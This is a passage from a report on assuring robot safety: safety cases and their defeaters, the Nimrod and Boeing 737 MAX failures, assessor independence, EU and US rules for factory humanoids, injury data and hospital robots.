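This criterion rarely rejects a harmless update, but it would miss a doubling of the rate more than half the time. A lower threshold or a longer trial would catch more bad updates. The maker should also test the rollback, because the old detector may not work with other software that has changed since.

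### Assurance arguments and benchmarks for updates

Each update can also undermine the argument that the robot is safe. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping that argument linked to its evidence throughout a robot's life, and presents a tool that regenerates parts of the argument when certain formal requirements or verification results change. The example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slowing down above one radiation level and halting above a higher one.

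In the full proposal, monitors on the robot could reopen a claim while the robot is in use. After an update, engineers would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then use estimates of cost and importance to decide which evidence to renew first. The team has implemented only the design stage, and engineers must still link the results of one of its two verification tools by hand.

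The tool would help a reviewer see which claims rest on old evidence, but it can follow only the links that engineers have recorded. In Waymo's case, someone would have had to link the claim that cars stay stopped for school buses to the software that predicts other vehicles' behaviour. Retraining a network also makes every claim that depends on it uncertain, so the tool would mostly reduce rechecking for the rest of the robot.

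Benchmarks could test how robots cope with updates. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a task normally, upgrading one of the robot's skills and then comparing the robot's log with a list of permitted actions. The robot can fail even if it completes the task, for example by relying on an assumption that was true only of the old skill.

The proposed score for this area averages five measures, including whether the software detects the upgrade and how often it violates its permissions. With equal weights, a robot with a 50% violation rate and perfect results on the other four measures would score 0.9 out of 1. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated the weights against real data, and they recommend publishing separate scores as well. A reviewer should look at the violations first. Even a perfect score would not show that a retrained detector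 still finds a worker leaning into a shelf, unless the test included that situation.

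## Judging the safety case and the independence of the assessor

A safety case combines the evidence discussed so far, such as a hazard analysis, test results, a proof and an update plan, into one argument, so that a reviewer can see which evidence supports which claim. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper for developers of robots in hazardous environments, recommends tracing each requirement from the design through to the finished system. The reviewer still has to judge whether the evidence for each requirement is good enough.

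### A safety case for a hospital corridor robot

Suppose a hospital wants a wheeled robot to carry linen and meals between six wards. The maker's top claim is that the robot is acceptably safe for this job on dry, level floors, at up to 0.8 metres per second, among patients, visitors and staff. The maker supports this claim with four smaller ones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
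| The robot stops before it hits a person | 3,000 staged approaches with a dummy and no missed stop; a calculated performance level of d for the stop | The dummy resembles the people in the corridors |
| The planner cannot override a stop | A proof about a model of the safety controller | The installed software matches the model |
| The robot keeps escape routes clear | Ten fire-alarm trials in an empty corridor | The alarm signal reaches the robot everywhere |
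| All of this remains true after approval | An update plan and a monthly review of the logs | The hospital tells the maker about changes to the building |

Makers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) lists its six elements. Goals are claims, strategies explain how a claim divides into smaller ones, and solutions are the evidence. The other three are context, assumptions and justifications. The strategy in the corridor robot's case is to deal with each hazard in turn, which works only if the maker has found all the hazards. A GSN example reproduced in the paper states this assumption in a single box. A reviewer should question it. The corridor robot's case, for instance, contains nothing about spilling hot soup or carrying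 an infection from one ward to another.

### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by what the doubt is about.

| Type | What it challenges | Example for the claim that the robot stops in time |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A wheelchair user's feet stick out above the scanner's beam, so the robot may hit them |
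| Undermining | The evidence | The testers used an earlier version of the detection software |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | 3,000 good stops are too few to support the claim |

The undercutting doubt is the easiest to overlook because the test result is true. But a robot with a clean record of this length could still miss about one stop in 1,000, or one every five days if people step into its path 200 times a day. The performance level does not cover this risk if it was calculated only for the stop circuit, because the circuit can't respond to a person the software has failed to detect.

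One way to find such doubts is to add the word "unless" to each claim. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) give the example of a claim that a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. They sorted defeaters from published safety arguments into seven categories, including faulty logic, changed operating conditions and invalid evidence. The list is a useful prompt, but it is based on only six safety arguments from ten papers, and they warn that it may steer people towards familiar doubts and away from new ones.

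One logical error on their list is assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. The corridor robot's safety case contains this error. In a fire, people fill the corridor and the robot stops for each of them, so it stands still in the middle of the escape route. The stopping tests and the fire-alarm trials could both have gone perfectly without revealing this, because nobody tested the two together.

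According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until its developers have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The maker of the corridor robot could fit a second scanner at foot height and repeat the tests with a wheelchair. Running enough staged approaches to rule out rare missed stops would be impractical, but the maker could measure whether a collision at 0.8 metres per second would injure a frail patient. If it might, the maker must slow the robot down or the hospital must knowingly accept the remaining risk. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reasons for raising or dismissing each doubt. A reviewer should read the dismissals first, because a maker under pressure to finish has the most to gain from a weak dismissal.

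Researchers have also used language models to generate defeaters, for example in *CoDefeater* (2024). The results are hard to judge. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports low agreement between two safety experts on the quality of a set of generated defeaters. The generated defeaters may well include a doubt the maker has missed, but someone still has to decide which doubts matter.

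### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a US standard for evaluating the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. It sets out what a safety case has to address, with long lists of things that could go wrong, but does not prescribe a design. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" and the lists as something design teams should add to. The organisation added autonomous trucks in the third edition, and its announcement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), mentions other products that work without human supervision. The scope is still written around driving, so the maker of a hospital robot could borrow the method but would have to identify many of the hazards itself.

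*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk as determined in the safety case, which lets whoever writes the case define what safe means. One maker might tolerate an injury every ten years and another an injury every year. A reviewer should therefore check the risk target before checking whether the robot meets it.

UL 4600 is stronger on what happens after approval. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard requires makers to monitor indicators that show whether the safety case is still valid, and to act when they show a violation. For the corridor robot, one indicator could be how often the bumper touches someone the scanner missed. If the safety case assumes one such contact per 1,000 hours and the logs show four in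 that time, the argument needs revising even if nobody has been hurt. The paper also proposes monitoring the indicators themselves, which could help reveal a broken bumper switch.

### Generating formal evidence automatically

Keeping a safety case up to date takes a lot of work, and engineers can easily forget to replace an old result. Yan and colleagues automated part of this work. An engineer writes each requirement in a fixed sentence pattern, and the software translates it into a formula, runs a model checker or theorem prover, and attaches the result to the matching claim, whether the check succeeded or failed. In the slowest of four case studies, translating the requirement and attaching the result took less than 0.7 seconds, not counting the verification.

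One case study is a robot that carries mail between eight offices and recharges at a ninth location. The top requirement is that it delivers the mail. Below this are three battery requirements, which Yan and colleagues verified with the model checker. They report, for example, that the chance of running out of power is below 50% at each of the eight offices.

A reviewer should check what these requirements permit. A robot with a 12% chance of running out of power at each office would have a 96% chance of running out somewhere, and would still pass. Another requirement is only that there is a path on which the robot does not get stuck, so a robot that nearly always got stuck could pass that too. The remaining one requires an average of more than eight moves before the battery is empty. This seems to follow from the battery's size, since it starts with 20 units and each move uses one.

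The case study demonstrates the software well, which was its purpose. It also shows how a safety case can contain correct proofs that give little support to the top claim. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the completeness of a safety case also depends on whether its claims and requirements are adequate, and they assume an engineer will review the case before it goes to a certification authority.

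### What regulators say they need

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies: the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority. They discussed what makes inspection robots hard to assure, what evidence is needed, and how safety cases for autonomous systems should differ from others. The paper groups their answers by theme without attributing them to particular bodies, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, the nuclear regulator wants stricter evidence than the aviation regulator.

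Workshop participants were keen on designing for assurance, which means planning a robot from the start to produce the evidence a regulator expects. This is good advice, because separating the safety controller from the planner is much easier during design than in a finished robot. However, people who attend a workshop on assurance are probably more willing to do this than the average robot company.

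The discussion covered four kinds of inspection robot, and they illustrate why regulators in different sectors can't simply share a standard safety case.

| Robot | Its job | What a reviewer would have to ask about a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | Inspect track, landslips and vegetation | Could it stop where a train will hit it? |
| Nuclear | Photograph a space containing radioactive material | Can anyone retrieve it if it stops there? |
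| Underwater | Inspect the supports of a pier | Is the surface clear of boats when it comes up? |
| Drone | Inspect from the air | Where can it land? |

The underwater robot surfaces automatically if its battery is low or a fault occurs. All four safety cases could include the claim "The robot enters a safe state after a fault", but the evidence for it would differ greatly from one case to another.

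### The Nimrod and arguing towards a fixed conclusion

The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. Someone who has to argue that a robot is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and overlook evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) calls Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook discussed earlier, probably the most prominent critic. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cites research indicating that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

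The best-documented example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

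Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's summary. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fatal fire hazard. BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings that it had finished the work, and the Ministry of Defence team later classed the fire hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

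Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. He also warns that GSN diagrams can become so complicated that they give false comfort. But he calls safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short and written in-house, with a major role for operators.

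Other defenders concede part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the claim that engineers always wait until the end of development to write safety cases, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* replies that a good safety case also examines why a system may be unsafe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) offers a practical way to do this, which is to write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. For the corridor robot, a nurse and an engineer could spend a day making the case that it will hurt a patient.

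The Nimrod safety case shows that a bad safety case can be worse than none, because people trusted it. It does not show that another method would have worked better, since people who were sure the aircraft was safe might have been just as careless with a checklist. A countercase seems a good remedy, provided that the people who write it have nothing to lose by showing that the system is unsafe.

### Who checks the assessor

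A maker usually chooses and pays its own assessor, even when the assessor is a notified body. An assessor known to be strict may therefore lose work to a more lenient one. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the assessor itself and charging the maker a fixed fee. But an assessor who is financially independent of the maker can still do a poor assessment. QinetiQ was advising the Ministry of Defence, not the manufacturer, and still failed to read the reports.

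UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may be an employee of the maker, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial 2021 guide by a principal contributor to the standard. UL revised the standard's parts on external and independent assessment in 2022. An employee knows the product well and can ask for data at any time, but their salary and promotion may depend on people who want the product to go on sale.

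The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong. Two of these airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. During development, Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tailplane at low speed. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. In 2020, a US House of Representatives committee cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the employees who did this delegated work perceived potential undue pressure.

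US regulators had relied on delegation for decades while flying became much safer, and it makes good use of scarce experts. But the regulator can lose the knowledge it needs to decide which tasks to delegate. For a robot, a reviewer should keep the job of checking at least the safety functions and any late change to them. If the maker of the corridor robot raised its top speed after the hazard analysis, for example, the reviewer would need to hear about it directly.

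Expertise is scarce outside aviation too. Haddon-Cave cites Tim Kelly's observation that safety cases need people with the skills to challenge their assumptions, which are too often missing. Assessing the corridor robot takes knowledge of machine learning, safety electronics and hospital work, and few people have all three. A small team that includes a porter may find more problems than a single expert.

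Trade secrecy limits what outsiders can check. According to the same guide, UL 4600 does not require a maker to reveal technical information from its safety case to the public or any third party. The assessment report covers how far the maker has met the standard's requirements, but not the contents of the safety case. Makers have legitimate secrets, such as training methods, which an assessor can inspect on the maker's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Makers have less reason to withhold the top claim, the operating limits and the accepted doubts from a hospital that is about to use the robot around patients.

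### What different audits can find

How much an assessor discovers also depends on whether they can examine the robot itself or only documents about it.

| Type of audit | What the assessor does | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document audit | Reads the safety case and follows its links | Open hazards, missing tests, results from an old software version | False results and hazards that nobody wrote down |
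| Process audit | Interviews staff and checks whether they followed their procedures | Skipped reviews, untrained testers, pressure to approve | An unsafe robot from a team that followed every procedure |
| Hands-on technical audit | Runs, measures and tries to defeat the robot | Blind spots, long stopping distances, the wrong software on the robot | Rare failures and situations the assessor does not try |

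A document audit is the cheapest kind of assessment and can be very effective. A careful reader of the Nimrod reports could probably have found the open hazards without inspecting an aircraft. But an assessor can check every link without judging whether the argument is good. The guide to UL 4600 describes the independent assessor's main job as auditing the completeness and traceability of the safety case, and leaves the substantive technical assessment to experts within the development team. The corridor robot's case might do rather well in such an audit, since every sub-claim has evidence.

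Process audits have a similar weakness. Haddon-Cave quotes a witness at the Ladbroke Grove rail inquiry who complained that audits tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. But process audits are still the best way to discover the kind of pressure that Boeing's employees reported, which would not appear in a technical file or a braking test.

Only a hands-on audit can reveal that a robot behaves differently from how its documents describe it. Road tests revealed such a difference in Volkswagen's cars. A hands-on audit works best after a document audit has shown where the safety argument is weak. In one day at the hospital, an assessor could compare the installed software with the tested version, push a wheelchair into the robot's path, and set off the fire alarm while volunteers fill the corridor.

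## Robots in factories and warehouses

Suppose a car plant in the EU wants a humanoid robot to carry crates of parts from a rack to an assembly line where people work. If the maker places the robot on the EU market in March 2027, it must meet the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Robots placed on the market before that date stay under the older directive, so two identical humanoids on one line may have had to meet different requirements.

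### Which parts an outsider must examine

A reviewer first needs to know which parts of the robot an outside body must assess. Annex I of the regulation lists the products that need special treatment, and humanoid robots are not among them. A notified body must assess the products in Part A of the list, which include lifts for servicing vehicles and two entries on machine learning. Point 5 covers separately sold safety components that use machine learning, have self-evolving behaviour and ensure safety functions. Point 6 covers machinery with such a system built in, but requires the assessment "in respect only of those systems".

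Part B contains mostly conventional machines, such as saws and presses, along with logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people. Makers of these products can declare conformity themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. For products in neither part of the list, the regulation provides only for assessment by the maker.

| Part of the humanoid | Who assesses it |
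|---|---|
| Laser scanner from a supplier (Part B) | The supplier, or a notified body if the supplier has not followed harmonised standards covering every requirement |
| Learned person detector that triggers a stop, built in by the robot's maker (Part A, point 6) | A notified body, if the detector counts as self-evolving |
| The same detector, bought as a separate component (Part A, point 5) | A notified body, before the component goes on sale |
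| Vision-language-action model that plans and moves (not listed) | The robot's maker |
| Learned balance software (not listed) | The robot's maker, unless a safety function depends on it |

The vision-language-action model controls nearly all of the robot's behaviour, but the maker's own declaration can cover it, with no outside check required before sale. The maker must still include the model in the risk assessment, and the whole robot must meet the safety requirements.

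There is a reasonable case for requiring regulators to verify only the robot's stop function and not the model that controls it, since a simple stop is far easier to verify and makes many of the model's mistakes harmless. However, a stop does not help if the robot leaves a crate on the edge of a shelf and the crate falls on someone an hour later.

The maker of a hand-loaded band saw must go to a notified body if no harmonised standard fully covers the saw, but the maker of a humanoid can assess the robot without one even if no standard covers it, because the requirement applies only to listed products. The European Commission can add categories to the list. A category that presents a serious risk belongs in Part A if it lacks standards or if the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain, and humanoids would probably meet both conditions.

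Makers have a commercial reason to call a function ordinary, but the label does not determine whether it is a safety function. If the maker relies on the balance software in its file to make the humanoid crouch before its power goes off, that software performs a safety function, even if the maker calls it motion control. A reviewer can find such cases by marking every place in the risk assessment where the maker relies on a learned component.

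A maker can also buy a person detector that a notified body has already assessed. According to the regulation's preamble, containing that detector does not by itself mean the robot needs a further certificate. This avoids duplicate work, but a detector that performed well on a fixed post may do worse on a head that sways as the robot walks, and it is up to the robot's maker to check this.

If a notified body has instead assessed a built-in detector, the body's number follows the CE marking on the robot. A buyer could easily take this to mean that the body had examined the whole robot, so the plant should ask for the certificate and check what it covers.

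### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The need for a notified body depends on whether a robot's behaviour is "self-evolving", a term that the regulation does not define. For most learned controllers, the maker trains the network, fixes its weights before sale and installs the same copy in every robot. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether the behaviour of such a model, which does not change during use, is self-evolving.

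Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it is, because the behaviour came from adaptive training, regardless of when that training took place. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems and would gain from this reading, but the law gives it some support. The preamble justifies outside assessment on the grounds that the systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected, all of which can be true of a frozen network. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which accompanied the original proposal, also questioned whether makers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale, a doubt that applies to frozen models too.

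The narrower reading relies on the ordinary meaning of "evolving", which hardly describes something that cannot change. The preamble exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network fits the first half of that description but arguably not the second, because nobody programmed its behaviour as a set of functions. The rule's wording seems to favour the narrower reading, although the wider one seems to serve its purpose better.

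The choice between the wide and narrow readings also affects two duties that apply whether or not the learned part performs a safety function. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within a "defined task and movement space", as discussed earlier, and, where relevant, must communicate its planned actions to operators, including "what it is going to do and why". On the wide reading, the humanoid's planner must meet both requirements even though no notified body checks it. On the narrow reading, a planner that the maker froze before sale may be exempt from both.

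The European Commission's official guide to the regulation was meant to help, but the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group is still writing it. In November 2025, the group had 41 experts working on AI in safety functions and expected draft texts by 12 January 2026 (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025). In April, the group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described a "wide variety of positions", which had led the head of the subgroup to write a base text for the others to comment on.

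*Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the software company IBF Solutions' running account of the work, reports that on 5 November 2026 the Commission's machinery experts endorsed four chapters, which cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. In October, the editorial group had still not fully agreed on the AI text.

The guide will not be binding, and a court could read the regulation differently, so the humanoid's maker would be wise to take any learned safety function to a notified body, whether or not it is frozen. An unnecessary assessment takes time and money, but skipping a compulsory one would mean selling the robot illegally.

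According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), certificates issued under the older directive remain valid until they expire, but products must still meet any new requirements that apply to them. A maker can get a supplementary certificate covering AI, cybersecurity or both.

### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act would have added its own duties for high-risk AI in machinery, such as those on data quality, human oversight and quality management. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, removed most of these duties by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the act's Annex I. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers should therefore not need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

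The Commission must add the corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. It will do this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers the legislators have given it. Until standards on high-risk AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can use those written for the AI Act and benefit from the same presumption of conformity.

The omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, but the definition still includes AI whose failure would endanger people. The humanoid's planner is meant to automate work, but its failure could make the robot drop a 15 kg crate on someone's foot, so it may well qualify. The Machinery Regulation's definition covers only components that are intended for a safety function and sold separately. The same planner could therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

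A safety component counts as high-risk AI only if the product it belongs to requires third-party assessment. A humanoid that relies on a conventional scanner and has no learned safety function does not require that assessment. The delegated acts have to cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, so the coming AI requirements might never apply to the humanoid's planner. This is probably the largest gap for a reviewer, and meeting the 2028 deadline would not close it.

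#### The unions' objection and industry's case

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the move. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) illustrate the confederation's case with a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create a protection that the law leaves out. They report that the Commission had started work on the amendment by August 2026, but that nobody knew precisely how each of the AI Act's requirements would carry over.

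Their complaint about two years in limbo is weaker than it sounds, because the same omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for AI built into products to 2 August 2028. Those duties would not have applied to a humanoid sold in 2027 even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The objection to the content is stronger, because the delegated acts must "reflect" the relevant requirements and provide a consistent level of protection, which leaves the Commission considerable discretion over the details.

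Industry mainly argues that two overlapping laws would make companies do the same work twice. Ståhl and Romani say that parts of the machinery industry lobbied persistently for the change, and that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The EU's legislators accepted that the laws might overlap. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, and a second set of paperwork is a heavier burden for them than for a large robot maker.

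Missing standards are another difficulty. In April 2026 the European Commission had nearly finished reviewing about 670 machinery standards, and expected to restrict some where they do not cover new requirements such as those on AI. Replying to a joint industry paper, ETUC pointed out that authorities can accredit notified bodies for AI without harmonised standards, by reviewing their procedures, the competence of their staff and demonstrations on test models. But without a common standard, two notified bodies could demand quite different evidence for the same person detector.

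Covering the whole machine under one law seems a sensible aim, because a reviewer has to judge the learned parts together with the brakes and the scanner. Whether workers lose protection will depend on the text of the delegated acts.

### Who is responsible for the finished application

Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025, the industrial robot standard, is for the robot's maker, and Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that combines the robot with grippers, fences and other machines to do a particular job. An industrial arm on its own has no particular job, so EU law usually treats it as partly completed machinery. The integrator who builds it into a working cell becomes the manufacturer of the complete machine, assesses it and signs the declaration of conformity. The final assessment is therefore made by someone who knows what the arm will hold and who will stand next to it.

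A general-purpose humanoid fits this scheme poorly. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine that lacks only the software for a "specific application foreseen by the manufacturer" counts as complete. A maker that sells the humanoid for carrying crates is therefore clearly responsible for the complete machine. But if the robot is sold to do whatever the customer teaches it, it is unclear whether anyone has foreseen a specific application. The maker might then call the robot partly completed and leave the final assessment to an integrator who knows little about how the model was trained. A reviewer should ask which company signed the declaration of conformity and whether that company has seen the maker's test results.

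A plant that builds robots for its own use counts as a manufacturer and has the same duties. If several humanoids and a conveyor work under common control, the risk assessment must also cover how they affect one another, since a robot may walk into another that has stopped safely.

Calling a project a trial does not by itself remove a plant's ordinary duties. The regulation exempts machinery specially built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, but this does not cover a trial on an assembly line. The omnibus allows member states to permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery, provided that they set detailed requirements and notify the Commission first.

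#### Robots that have to balance

Existing standards largely rely on industrial robots staying where they are when their power goes off, which a balancing humanoid may not do. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap with safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether legged or wheeled. It was still in development in August 2026. Even after publication, it would create a presumption of conformity in the EU only once the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal.

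Until then, the maker has to justify its own solution in the technical file. A reviewer should ask for tests in which the robot loses power while walking, turning and lifting its heaviest permitted crate, and for the longest time it takes to sit down safely. The reviewer should also check how far away people must stay. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall that falls without bending reaches 1.7 metres from its feet, and it could reach farther if it stumbles first or is holding a crate in front of it. A warning not to approach the robot would not protect the assembly workers if they stand 1.2 metres away.

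### The American approach

In the United States, no agency approves an industrial robot before a company uses it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers, not robot makers, and has no standard specifically for robots. It applies general rules, such as those on guarding machines and isolating their power during maintenance. It also relies on the general duty clause of a 1970 law, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

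Committees of makers, users and other experts set out the technical detail in voluntary consensus standards, such as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218:2025. Departing from such a standard is not in itself illegal, but OSHA can use the standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. Recognition is harder to show for humanoids because no published standard describes the danger of one falling over. A warning in the maker's manual would help OSHA's case, since an employer who had read it could hardly claim to be unaware of the hazard.

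Inspection has a clear advantage over approval before sale because an inspector sees the robot in the actual plant, after the integrator has installed it and the workers have developed their own workarounds. But OSHA and the state agencies it works with have had only about 1,850 inspectors for more than 8 million workplaces, or over 4,000 each. Many inspections therefore follow a complaint or an injury.

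The EU has a similar shortage, and the European Commission counts under-resourced market surveillance authorities among the main weaknesses of its current system. On both sides of the Atlantic, a humanoid can start work before any outsider has examined its planner. But a European maker must already have written down why the robot is safe, and authorities can demand to see that explanation.

### What the injury records show

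A reviewer could in principle use injury records to judge which hazards deserve the most attention. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched federal records of workplace deaths from 1992 to 2017 and found 41 that involved robots. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) searched the severe injury reports that employers file with OSHA and found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022, which caused 93 injuries. Fixed robots often amputated fingers, while mobile robots mostly broke bones in legs and feet.

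These figures are useful for choosing what to test. They suggest, for example, that a reviewer should watch someone clear a jam as well as normal operation. They don't give an injury rate, because neither source records how many hours the robots worked. The searches also found only reports that mentioned a robot, and the severe injury reports leave out minor injuries and the states that run their own safety programmes.

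Robots can also hurt people without touching them. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots and found that those with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries but about 77% more of the less severe kind. A likely reason is that robots remove some heavy work and make the rest faster and more repetitive. Stopping-distance tests would not reveal this harm, but the Machinery Regulation addresses it by requiring designers to reduce strain, including by "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". A reviewer at the car plant should therefore check whether the humanoid sets the pace for the people it supplies.

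Europe's data have similar weaknesses. The European Commission hired a contractor to analyse accidents involving high-risk machinery, but national data were inconsistent and reporting methods differed. The European Injury Database, which would have added accidents outside work, was incompatible with the other sources. Member states and industry both stressed the need to find out whether the machine was at fault in each accident.

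These weaknesses affect the law directly, because the Commission uses accident data to decide what belongs in Annex I. Member states had until 20 July 2025 to supply their first set of data, with further sets due every five years, according to minutes published by the European Commission (2025). Few humanoids were at work by then, and the next regular set is not due until 2030. The Commission can act before people get hurt, because it may also consider close calls and other relevant information, and a member state can raise a concern at any time.

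A clean record so far would be weak evidence that humanoid robots are safe. If 1,000 of them each worked 2,000 hours in a year without seriously injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 serious injuries per million hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the same fleet would seriously injure about three people a year on average.

### The lawsuit against Figure

In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleged that Figure had fired him in September, days after he made his most direct and best-documented safety complaints. According to the lawsuit, impact tests showed that a robot could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull, and a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash about 6 mm deep in a steel refrigerator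 door. Gruendel also alleged that the company had gutted a safety plan after presenting it to investors.

Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court. A complaint gives only one side's case, so a reviewer should not treat Gruendel's claims as established facts about the robots.

Some of the claims are easy to check with access to the company's records or a robot. An assessor could repeat the impact tests with a force gauge and check whether the robot can reach the same speed when people are nearby. A robot that strikes very hard in a test may still have a safety function that reliably limits its speed around workers.

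The company would not have had to give the impact results to any American regulator before the robots started work. In the EU, the results belong in the technical file, which an authority could ask to see. But if the humanoid had no learned safety function, nobody outside the company would have to read them before it started work.

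## Robots in hospitals

Who examines a hospital robot before it moves among patients depends on whether it is legally a medical device. In the United States and the EU, a robot is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to serve a similar purpose such as compensating for a disability.

| Robot | Medical device? | Outside review before use in the US | Outside review before use in the EU |
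|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | Yes | FDA | Notified body |
| Powered exoskeleton that helps a patient relearn to walk | Yes | FDA | Usually a notified body |
| Corridor robot that carries linen and meals | Normally not | None | None, unless it has a learned safety function that counts as self-evolving |

The corridor robot discussed earlier could therefore reach the wards without any medical review, and EU law treats it as machinery, like the factory humanoid. Classifying robots by purpose is sensible for floor polishers, but it is a poor guide to the harm a robot can do. A bump that a warehouse worker would barely notice could knock over an 85-year-old patient and break her hip.

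Falls are also a main danger of exoskeletons. The FDA requires exoskeleton makers to supply clinical test results and a training programme, but the maker of the corridor robot does not have to test it with any patients.

A change of purpose can change whether a robot legally counts as a medical device. Carrying a locked drawer of medicines is transport, but software that decides which dose a patient receives is very probably a medical device. A reviewer should therefore compare the maker's stated purpose with its advertising and with what the robot does on the ward.

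### The American routes

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A new robot usually reaches the market by one of three routes.

| Route | When it applies | Evidence about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The robot is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate | Mainly laboratory tests and comparison with the predicate; clinical data if the FDA considers them necessary |
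| De Novo | No suitable predicate exists, but the risk is low or moderate | Tests, often including clinical ones, showing that the proposed controls keep the risk acceptable |
| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III, the highest risk class | Direct evidence that the device is safe and effective, normally from clinical trials |

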